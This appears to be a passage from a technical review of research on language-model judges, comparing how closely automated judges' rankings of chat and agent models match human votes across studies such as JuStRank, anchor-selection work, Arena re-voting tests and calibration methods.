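The scoring format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The average τ was 0.75 for numerical ratings, 0.74 for verbal ratings, 0.71 for comparisons with an anchor and 0.68 for the probability of "yes". But the best format differed between models, as this selection shows. All figures are τ between the human ranking and the judge's ranking by Bradley–Terry strengths.

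| Judge | Number | Verbal rating | Anchor | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Mistral Large was one of the best judges when it scored answers with a number, but the worst of all 48 when Gera and colleagues used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score. These probabilities were usually very close to 0 or 1, so the differences between answers were often tiny. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4o mini with an anchor and worse in the other three formats. A team therefore has to test the exact prompt and format it plans to use, because it can't infer much from how the same model did in another set-up.

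Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. This fits the theory that the distribution of errors matters as well as their number, but the comparison doesn't test it well because the two benchmarks used different prompts and somewhat different instructions for the judge. Developers of reward models also often aim for a high RewardBench score, which could inflate some of the results.

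Gao and colleagues ran a better controlled test with AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human votes on the answers of 22 models. They ordered the same judges in two ways, first by how often their verdicts matched the votes and then by how well their rankings of the 22 models matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even though they were based on the same prompts, answers and votes. The second order was very similar to the one they got from Chatbot Arena, which has different prompts and models. So how well a judge ranks models on one dataset seems easier to predict from how well it ranks them on another than from how often its verdicts match human votes.

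### Decisiveness and bias

Gera and colleagues call a judge's tendency to exaggerate margins its decisiveness, and measure it by fitting a curve to the judge's win rates:

judge's win rate ≈ F(human win rate; α, α)

F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α. If α is 1, the curve is a straight line and the judge's margins match the human ones. When α is above 1, the curve is S-shaped and pushes win rates towards 0% or 100%, and when α is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%.

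When α is a whole number, F is the chance that a majority of 2α − 1 people prefer a version, if each of them independently prefers it with a probability equal to the human win rate. A judge with an α of 2 exaggerates as much as a majority vote of three people would, and one with an α of 5 as much as a majority vote of nine.

| Human win rate | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 62% |
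| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

The judges' α values ranged from 0.6 to 5.5. GPT-4o's α was 5.5 when it gave verbal ratings and 2.2 when it gave numbers, so the value depends on the rating format as well as the model. Gera and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges' win rates can be more extreme than humans'. Arena's votes come from many people with different tastes, which makes human win rates less extreme, and judges may rely on signs that an answer comes from a strong model. The difference between formats suggests that the cause lies with the judges, since the human votes were the same each time, but Gera and colleagues don't consider the matter settled.

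More decisive judges tended to rank models better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and τ. Part of this correlation is probably unavoidable because, as the theory section explained, a judge that makes many random errors has win rates close to 50%, which lowers both α and τ. There are also clear exceptions. When scored by the probability of "yes", Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest α of all, yet its τ of 0.74 was higher than that of many judges with an α above 2. It understated the margins between models but mostly ranked them in the right order.

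The standard deviation of the corrected leans, which Gera and colleagues call δ, ranged from 0.06 to 0.14. δ correlated with τ (−0.56) about as strongly as decisiveness did, but δ and decisiveness were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they measure different things.

Even the judges with the highest τ had a δ of about 0.08, so a model's average win rate typically differed from the fitted curve's prediction by about eight percentage points. That is enough to reverse a preference of 55% to 45%. The differences in prompts and chance in the human votes account for some of this gap, so δ overstates the judge's own bias.

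Many judges shared the same biases. Most of them strongly overrated Athene-70B, an open model, and often ranked it first. They underrated the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th and the judges gave a median rank of 38. Combining several judges' verdicts would not remove an error that most of them make. Judges favoured their own answers less consistently. Llama 3 70B favoured itself by 9 to 15 points in three of the four formats, while GPT-4o mini slightly underrated itself in two.

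### Which parts of the procedure matter

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in prompts, scale and scoring method, so comparing them doesn't show which difference improves agreement with human rankings. Gao and colleagues varied the parts separately. They ranked the same 18 models using both sets of prompts, 12 judges, several types of verdict and several ways of combining verdicts, then compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

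The choice of judge made the largest difference. The table shows ρ for some of the judges when they compared every pair of models and picked the better answer.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
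| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

All 12 judges did better with Arena-Hard's prompts in this set-up. But when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time and Gao and colleagues turned the scores into a Bradley–Terry ranking, ρ was higher with AlpacaEval's prompts (0.88) than with Arena-Hard's (0.72).

Rankings usually matched the human leaderboard less closely when judges used Arena-Hard's five-point scale than when they simply chose between two answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, ρ fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and with GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Gao and colleagues followed Arena-Hard in counting a strong preference as three times as many wins as a slight one, so a judge that uses "much better" carelessly can distort the ranking even if it picks the right answers. They suspect that weaker judges also have trouble following the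 more complex instructions.

This may explain why the two studies conflict. In JuStRank, scoring single answers worked better than comparing them, while Gao and colleagues found that comparisons worked better for weaker judges and about equally well for strong ones. JuStRank's comparisons used a five-point scale and a single anchor, so its result probably reflects that combination more than comparing answers in general.

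Gao and colleagues found that agreement fell sharply on close pairs for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, for example, τ fell by 0.25 when they counted only pairs of models within about 40 Arena points of each other. A 40-point gap means people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. The fall in τ means the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by about 12 percentage points. For agents as similar as the support team's, the 0.94 in the table is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge would pick the right one.

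### Choosing the anchor

Most judge leaderboards compare every model with a single anchor model to reduce the number of verdicts needed. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version (500 hard questions and 250 creative writing tasks). Five judges with downloadable weights compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, giving about 173,000 verdicts per judge. The researchers could then calculate the ranking each judge would have produced with any of the 22 models as the anchor.

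The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, and models in the middle made the best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst anchor was o3, the strongest model of the 22. The table shows each judge's τ with Chatbot Arena's ranking when the judge compared all pairs, when it used its best anchor, and when it used its worst.

| Judge | All pairs | Best anchor | Worst anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
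| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3's average over all anchors was 0.48, about the same as for comparing all pairs. The best anchor appears to do better than comparing all pairs, but it was selected from 22 results after they were known.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge, because the gap between a judge's best and worst anchors (0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge) was at least as large as the gap between the best and worst judges (0.18). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's relative importance, since it covers 22 anchors but only five judges, and the range tends to widen with more results. Even so, choosing an anchor deserves as much care as choosing a judge.

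A very strong anchor is a poor choice because it beats nearly every version. If two versions both lose to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. For example, o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak anchor is also a poor choice because nearly every version beats it.

We can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how many prompts a judge needs. Suppose the judge prefers X to Y 60% of the time. If it compares them directly, it needs about 195 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it instead compares each with an anchor halfway between them in strength, X wins 55% of the time and Y 45%, and the judge needs about 380 prompts if its verdicts are independent. If the anchor beats both about 95% of the time, X wins 5.7% and Y 3.9%, and the judge needs about 2,100 prompts.

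Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as the share of cases, across all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models get different verdicts against it. If verdicts are only wins and losses, and an anchor beats a share s of the models on a prompt, the prompt separates about 2s(1 − s) of the pairs. This is 50% for an anchor that beats half the models and 18% for one that beats nine in ten. The measured figures were higher because the judges also distinguished slight from strong preferences. They ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini, and more informative anchors gave rankings closer to the one from comparing all pairs of models.

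Detecting a 55% preference with the paper's test takes 617 informative prompts, fewer than the 780 in the previous section because the test is one-sided. Since many prompts are uninformative, a benchmark would need about 1,010 prompts with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3 as the anchor. Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few in either case.

A team can identify bad anchors from a small sample. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative anchors were from ten prompts and at least eight models, and the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results. Whether a model is middling depends on the other models in the set, so a leaderboard has to change its anchor as models improve.

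The support team doesn't need an outside anchor, because comparing its three agents with an anchor takes three verdicts per request, the same number as comparing them with each other. If the team only wants to know whether either new agent beats the current one, the current agent is the natural anchor and two verdicts per request are enough, but the team shouldn't then draw conclusions about which new agent is better.

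### Newer models and newer judges

In the anchor study's column for all pairs, the best judge reached a τ of 0.51 with the human ranking, so it put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The best judges in the 2024 studies had a τ above 0.8 and got fewer than one pair in ten wrong.

The judges are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower correlation, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B are more capable than most of those in JuStRank. The 22 newer models they ranked were all reasonably strong, and much closer in ability than Gao and colleagues' 18, which ranged from Vicuna-33B, an early open chatbot, to GPT-4 Turbo. A wide range like that raises the correlation. The human reference was also less suitable, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared rankings on hard questions and creative writing tasks with Arena's ranking for text prompts of all kinds. Stronger commercial judges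 might do better, and so might the best models of late 2026. The median τ was 0.67 in Han and Kim's re-vote, which included commercial models as judges.

When models have similar scores, their ranks on a judge leaderboard also change by chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 hard questions, and ran the test three times with identical settings. GPT-4.1 mini's score varied by about one point, but it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models because several other models scored within about two points of it.

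The individual verdicts changed far more than the score. On average, the result changed for 21% of prompts from one run to the next. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it, so the changes nearly cancelled out. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the score fell by four points and the share of ties rose from 19% to 44%. Yorke collected no human votes, so these results measure the judge's stability but not its accuracy. They do mean that a team shouldn't attach importance to a difference of a few places on such a leaderboard.

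Some recent benchmarks still report correlations as high as AlpacaEval's. *DR-Arena* (2026) ranks AI systems that research questions on the web. Its ranking has a ρ of 0.94 with the ranking from human votes in Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models with web search. But the comparison covers only six models, so the confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1. With six models, a ρ of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent models.

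A good correlation on existing models may also fail to hold for a new model trained to score well with a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with a different language model as the judge. The trained model came second on both halves of Arena-Hard's second version. On creative writing it scored 90.8%, just behind o3's 92.4%. People are unlikely to rank it so high. If the support team uses its judge's verdicts to improve an agent, it can't rely on a correlation it measured with earlier agents and needs new human votes.

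More prompts would not have raised the low agreement in the anchor study. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare all pairs on random subsets of the prompts, the average τ with the human ranking was about the same with 50 prompts as with 750. Random errors by the judge would have mattered less with more prompts, so the remaining disagreement must come mostly from judges that favour some models more than people do, from voters whose own prompts asked for different things, or from models so close that the human ranking is itself uncertain. Comparing the judge with a separate leaderboard can't distinguish between these causes, because nobody voted on the answers that the judge read.

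## Judges re-voting on comparisons that humans voted on

A tighter test has the judge vote on the same prompts and pairs of answers that people have already voted on, so a difference in prompts can't explain any disagreement between the judge and the voters. Researchers can also calculate verdict-level and version-level agreement from the same comparisons. The support team would run this test by showing customers the same pairs of replies that its judge reads, instead of relying on past A/B tests.

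Even on the same comparison, a Chatbot Arena voter knows what they wanted from the prompt because they wrote it, while the judge has only the text. The voter may also skim a long answer that the judge processes in full.

### Nine models and five judges

Han and Kim, whose method earlier sections describe, preregistered their test, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They expected judges to disagree with people on many individual comparisons but to rank models in nearly the same order, as other researchers had reported.

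They started from about 135,000 Arena battles from April to July 2025 and kept those with a single prompt and a vote for one of the two answers. They then drew 4,000 of these battles among nine heavily used models, about 120 for each of 33 pairs of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the human votes, followed by two OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one model each from Alibaba and Mistral, and three Claude models from Anthropic.

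Two of the five judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are Anthropic's larger models. The other three are cheaper models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the judging cost about $157.

Han and Kim measured verdict-level agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

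Chance agreement is how often verdicts and votes would match if they were unrelated but each kept its usual mix of choices. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose voters pick left and right equally often, and a judge does the same except on the 15% of battles it calls a tie. Chance agreement is then 42.5%. If the judge matches the voter on 70% of the battles in which it picks a winner, observed agreement is 59.5% and κ is 0.30. Ties lower κ here because the voters in this sample never chose a tie, so even a judge that matched the vote every time it picked a winner would only reach 0.74.

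| Judge | κ | τ | ρ | Pairs of models in human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 21 of 36 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 32 of 36 |

The median κ was 0.22, which means the judge matched roughly 64% of votes when it picked a winner. Luna's κ was 0.05, or about 54% of votes, hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

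The median τ was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.72. Han and Kim had set 0.8 as the threshold for calling the rankings stable, so their hypothesis failed. The median judge reversed six of the 36 pairs and could have reversed at most three to meet the threshold.

Two weaknesses in the study have little effect on this result. First, Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, so Luna's poor results may be due to the setting rather than the model. But without Luna, the median τ is still only 0.78. Second, Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge, a model with downloadable weights, but dropped it after seeing the three Anthropic judges' results. They say the reason was logistical. Even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median only to 0.78.

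The small number of models is a more serious problem. By the formula given earlier, a ρ of 0.78 on nine models has an interval from about 0.14 to 0.96. Han and Kim also simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but placed their disagreements at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the simulated range, so we can't tell from the rankings alone whether a judge disagreed with people at random or consistently favoured certain models.

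### Why the cheaper judges did better

Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters more closely than the two larger Anthropic models did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. If they are right, Opus could be better at identifying the correct answer even though it is worse at predicting which answer people choose.

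Part of the reason may be specific to this set of models. Voters ranked Anthropic's three models last, and Opus and Sonnet both rated them higher than the voters did. For example, both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while human votes ranked it seventh. If voters had ranked Anthropic's models highest, the same lean would have lowered τ less.

A team couldn't have identified the better judges by their consistency. Opus was the most consistent when Han and Kim swapped the order of the answers (89% of battles, compared with 83% for Haiku).

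### The same test on more models

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, ran a similar test on 55 models. Eight judges with downloadable weights each re-voted on about 25,000 Arena battles. They scored both answers, presented in both orders, from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. Their κ was 0.15 to 0.23, even lower than in Han and Kim's study, but their ρ with the human ranking was 0.87 to 0.98.

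They repeated the test with seven of the judges on the same Arena release that Han and Kim used, this time with 52 models. κ ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 and ρ from 0.75 to 0.94. One judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had a κ about as low as Luna's, but its ρ was 0.90 and Luna's was 0.22.

The κ values in the two studies aren't fully comparable. Kargi and Salinas kept human ties, which made up about 40% of the votes in their main dataset, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a tie. When the voter and the judge both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. The 52 models probably also differed more in strength than Han and Kim's nine, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

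So a judge with a low κ can still produce a good ranking, and rejecting it for its κ alone would be a mistake. Assuming that the ranking will be fine is equally risky, since Luna's ranking wasn't.

### When more verdicts don't help

Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needs before it reliably picks the same winner as people. They used the 23 pairs of models on which voters split at least 60% to 40%. For each pair, they drew 25, 50 or 100 verdicts at random, with repeats allowed, and did this 1,000 times. A sample size was enough for a pair if at least 95% of the draws had the same winner as the full set of human votes. The table shows how many pairs met this threshold at each sample size, for each source of verdicts.

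| Source | 25 | 50 | 100 | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite (same result for each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The comparison slightly favours the human votes, because those same votes determined the winner they have to reproduce. Even so, on about eight of the pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts to reproduce the winner than people needed votes. A team using one of these judges would have done nearly as well with 25 verdicts as with 100.

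For the other three judges, more verdicts often didn't help. On the unsettled pairs, the judge's own win rate was either too close to 50% for these sample sizes or favoured the wrong model. As the theory predicts, no number of verdicts can correct a judge that favours the wrong model. Han and Kim conclude that a small set of human votes, enough to show which judge suits the task, is more useful than extra verdicts.

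### A second judge in place of human votes

A team without human votes might check its judge against another developer's model and be more confident in the result if both pick the same agent. Han and Kim tested this check on the 23 pairs where human votes showed a statistically significant winner. They counted a judge as having reached a conclusion if the win rate from its votes differed significantly from 50%, and two judges as agreeing if they reached the same conclusion.

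| Judge or pair of judges | Conclusions reached | Correct by human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 |

On average, 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared were correct, compared with 80% for single judges. All of the gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no gain because each made only one mistake, and it was the same one. When either was combined with Luna, the two judges shared no conclusion on 15 of the 23 pairs, and the better judge had got most of those right on its own.

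Han and Kim point out that a user can't tell these situations apart, since agreement with a good judge looks the same as agreement with a bad one. That is true of a single comparison, but over many comparisons a team would notice that two judges agreed on only a third of them and that something was wrong with one or the other. It would still need human votes to find out which.

A majority vote among all five judges was right on 20 of the 21 pairs for which it reached a conclusion. It beat three of the judges but not Haiku or Flash-Lite, which matters if the team can't tell which judge is best.

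Arena's own analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026), is less encouraging. It reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If that is a relative increase, a model whose answers people choose 40% of the time would choose its own answers 68% of the time. According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most of them also favoured the answers of related models. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter had picked it only 60.6% of the time.

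The 60.6% figure is for single battles and doesn't directly measure rankings, but a support team that treated a unanimous panel as a substitute for a customer's vote would clearly be overconfident.

### Calibrating a judge to human votes

Human votes can also correct the size of a judge's margins. Kargi and Salinas found that all eight of their judges exaggerated the differences between models, rating strong ones too high and weak ones too low, as Gera and colleagues had measured in JuStRank. On Arena's scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, the judges' ratings were off by 46 points on average. An error of that size makes an even match look like a 57% win rate for one model.

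Kargi and Salinas trace the stretching to the practice of counting every verdict as a full win or loss. Their judges agreed with voters only 53% of the time when they gave the two answers nearly the same score, and 85% when the scores differed by more than four points. The correction converts each score difference s into a probability:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

β comes from human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a one-point difference counts as a 62% chance of winning and a four-point difference as 88%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities reduced the average error from 46 points to 18. The order of the models hardly changed, with ρ moving by about 0.01 at most. This kind of calibration therefore makes the margins more accurate, but it won't fix the ranking if a judge puts the agents in the wrong order.

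Re-voting with automated judges can also fail. On a collection of French conversations, two Qwen judges' score differences carried almost no information about which answer people preferred. Calibration lowered the judges' errors in points but reduced ρ from 0.81 to 0.58 for one and from 0.85 to 0.66 for the other. The first judge reversed its choice on 47% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, a warning sign that a team can check for without human votes.

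Arena uses a different kind of calibrated judge on its public leaderboard. Since 30 July 2026 its AutoEval scores have given new models a provisional rating while human votes accumulate, as Arena describes them. The judge is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its own votes, and it works in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts and answers from its live battles.
2. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer takes the place of one of the two originals.
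3. The reward model scores both answers. The difference between the scores becomes a fractional vote, so a difference of 0.4 would count as 60% of a win.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score by its usual method.

The human votes put the new model's rating on the existing scale. Once enough people have voted on the new model itself, Arena updates the rating.

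No person has voted on the replacement answers, so Arena can check AutoEval only by comparing its final ratings with those from later votes. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released after that. AutoEval's ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live ratings. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

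These differences are very small. A 10-point lead means that people prefer the better model only about 51.4% of the time, and detecting such a preference from scratch would take nearly 10,000 votes. The general-purpose judges in earlier sections had trouble with differences of 40 points. Testing on later models made sense, because the reward model could not have learned from old votes how people rate them. But the test covers at most three months of new models, and Arena says that the reward model needs updating as preferences and models change.

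Arena also has a commercial interest in these results. It announced an annualised run rate of $100 million in June 2026 and a $200 million funding round at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October. Its two analyses report that ordinary judges are poor substitutes for human voters and that a judge trained on Arena's votes is a good one. Both findings, if true, make Arena's main asset, its collection of human votes, worth more. Han and Kim's results make the finding about ordinary judges more credible. The finding about the trained judge still needs an outside test, preferably one that shows whether AutoEval's errors favour particular developers.

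The support team has hundreds of votes rather than millions, so it probably can't copy AutoEval. It could fit a single number, such as β, with a few hundred votes.

### Noisy votes or different standards

Low agreement on single comparisons may mean either that a single vote is a poor guide to what most people would prefer, or that the judge applies different standards than people do. As the theory section showed, different standards are the greater risk to a ranking.

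Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles in which all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5% of those battles. The difference may suggest a shared bias, but does not establish one.

Noisy votes can produce the same numbers. Suppose the voter picks the less popular answer in a quarter of battles, and each judge independently picks the more popular one 85% of the time. All three judges then disagree with the voter in 15.6% of battles, compared with 3.4% if their disagreements with the voter were independent. A quarter is a plausible error rate for voters, since Chiang and colleagues found that Arena users disagreed with careful experts on 17% to 27% of battles. Han and Kim have only one vote per battle, so they can't use these numbers to separate the two explanations.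 But they report that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about a pair of models, which suggests that much of the disagreement averaged out.

Arena's 60.6% is harder to explain by noise alone. In the same example, twelve judges that all agreed would almost certainly have picked the more popular answer, and the voter would have matched them 75% of the time. The 2026 models may be so close that people split more evenly between their answers. How ties are counted also matters, because a unanimous panel can't match a voter who chose neither answer, and more than a quarter of the otherwise usable votes in Han and Kim's source data were ties.

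Other evidence shows that some judges really do have different standards. Luna reached the wrong conclusion on seven of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner. If its errors had been random, fewer than one such mistake would have been likely. The leans towards each developer's models, in percentage points, point the same way:

| | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
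| Human ranks of its models | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Haiku | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Sonnet | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Opus | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

Han and Kim read the Flash-Lite row as a preference for Google's models, but Flash-Lite may only have exaggerated the voters' preferences. Its leans, like Haiku's, fall steadily from the models voters liked most to those they liked least, as exaggeration alone would produce. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus, Sonnet and Luna favoured the three models that voters put last. Different standards are a better explanation, although Luna's disabled reasoning may have contributed.

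Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If this is right, the votes reflect a consistent taste that those judges miss, because training can't make a model better at predicting pure noise.

Voters' standards can also change, but this seems to affect some votes more than others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same network address. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. When a team reuses old votes to check a judge, votes that pick a winner are therefore a steadier reference than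 "both are bad" votes.

The support team can check whether disagreements come from noise or from different standards by collecting more votes on the same requests. It could take 100 requests on which the judge and a customer disagreed, mix them with 100 on which they agreed, and show each to three more customers. If most of the new customers agree with the judge, the first customer's vote was probably noise. If they agree with the first customer, and the requests mostly involve the same agent, the judge is biased against something customers like about that agent.

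## Studies of agents that act over many steps

Automated judges and people can disagree about an agent simply because they saw different things, which is less of a problem when both read the same two chat answers. To handle a refund, for example, one of the support team's agents looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and tells the customer what it did. The customer sees the conversation and, some days later, whether the money has arrived. The judge might read the conversation, the log of tool calls, the order database afterwards, or all of these.

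Three studies from the second half of 2026 compare judges' rankings of agents with a reference. *DSArena* covers agents that analyse data, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate a phone, and *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) covers customer-service agents. Only *DSArena* uses human preference as its reference. The other two test whether judges rank agents by how often they complete the task, a different question that the support team also cares about.

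### What the judge sees

Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make it agree with people more often. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had users give a web task to two agents and vote for the better run after seeing each agent's output and an animation of its browser. GPT-4o then judged 25 of the same comparisons. It matched the user's vote 68% of the time when given both the written log and the animation, 79% with the log alone and 48% with the animation alone. The gap between 68% and 79% is only two or three votes, and GPT-4o is long out of date. But the test is easy to repeat, and worth repeating with each kind of evidence a team can give its judge.

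The votes were hard to reproduce. When new people judged the same 25 comparisons, their majority choice matched the original vote on only 63% of them, mostly because they differed on when to call a tie. Once the researchers removed ties, the majority matched the original vote every time. The new voters took 57 seconds per comparison on average, which is probably too little time to follow two browsing sessions closely.

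For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators label every step of agents' runs on 305 computer tasks. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. The researchers then gave judges whole runs, with up to hundreds of screenshots in one request, and scored them out of 100 with a measure that weights "yes" and "no" labels equally. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94 on whether a step completed a subgoal, compared with 98 for a second person. It scored 75 on whether a step made progress, compared with 94 for the person, and 62 on whether the subgoal was possible at all, compared with 92.

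A good judge can usually tell whether an agent finished its task, but is much worse at telling how well an unfinished run was going. It may therefore have trouble ranking two versions that complete about as many tasks and differ mainly in how far they get before failing.

### Data-science agents and their users' votes

On DSArena, users upload a dataset and ask for an analysis. The user picks one model, the site adds a second, and both do the analysis. The user then compares the two complete analyses, including their reports, code and files, which are shown in random order without model names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 agents. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, winning 14.5%.

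Three judges re-voted on 500 of the comparisons. The intervals in the table come from the formula given earlier.

| Judge | Verdicts that match the vote | ρ with the human ranking | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 | −0.10 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 | −0.19 to 0.83 |

The judges' verdict-level agreement differs by one percentage point (five comparisons), but their ρ differs by almost 0.2. Verdict-level agreement was also a poor guide to the ranking in the chat studies.

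The judges read both reports, but their agreement of 66% to 67% with users' votes is also probably lower than they would have reached by always picking the higher-rated agent. We estimate from the fitted ratings that this strategy would match about 74% of the votes if every pair of agents met equally often. The ratings come from the same votes, which makes the estimate slightly too high, but not by enough to change the comparison.

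The low rank correlations are weaker evidence, because 500 comparisons spread over 66 pairs of agents average only seven or eight per pair. Some pairs had far fewer, since users chose one of the two models. In the full data, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in 551 comparisons and Claude Sonnet 5 in 102. A sample of 500 with the same proportions would include Claude Sonnet 5 about 25 times, spread over 11 opponents. Even with all 2,038 votes, the agents ranked fifth to tenth are within 82 rating points of each other, and their confidence intervals are roughly 70 to 130 points wide.

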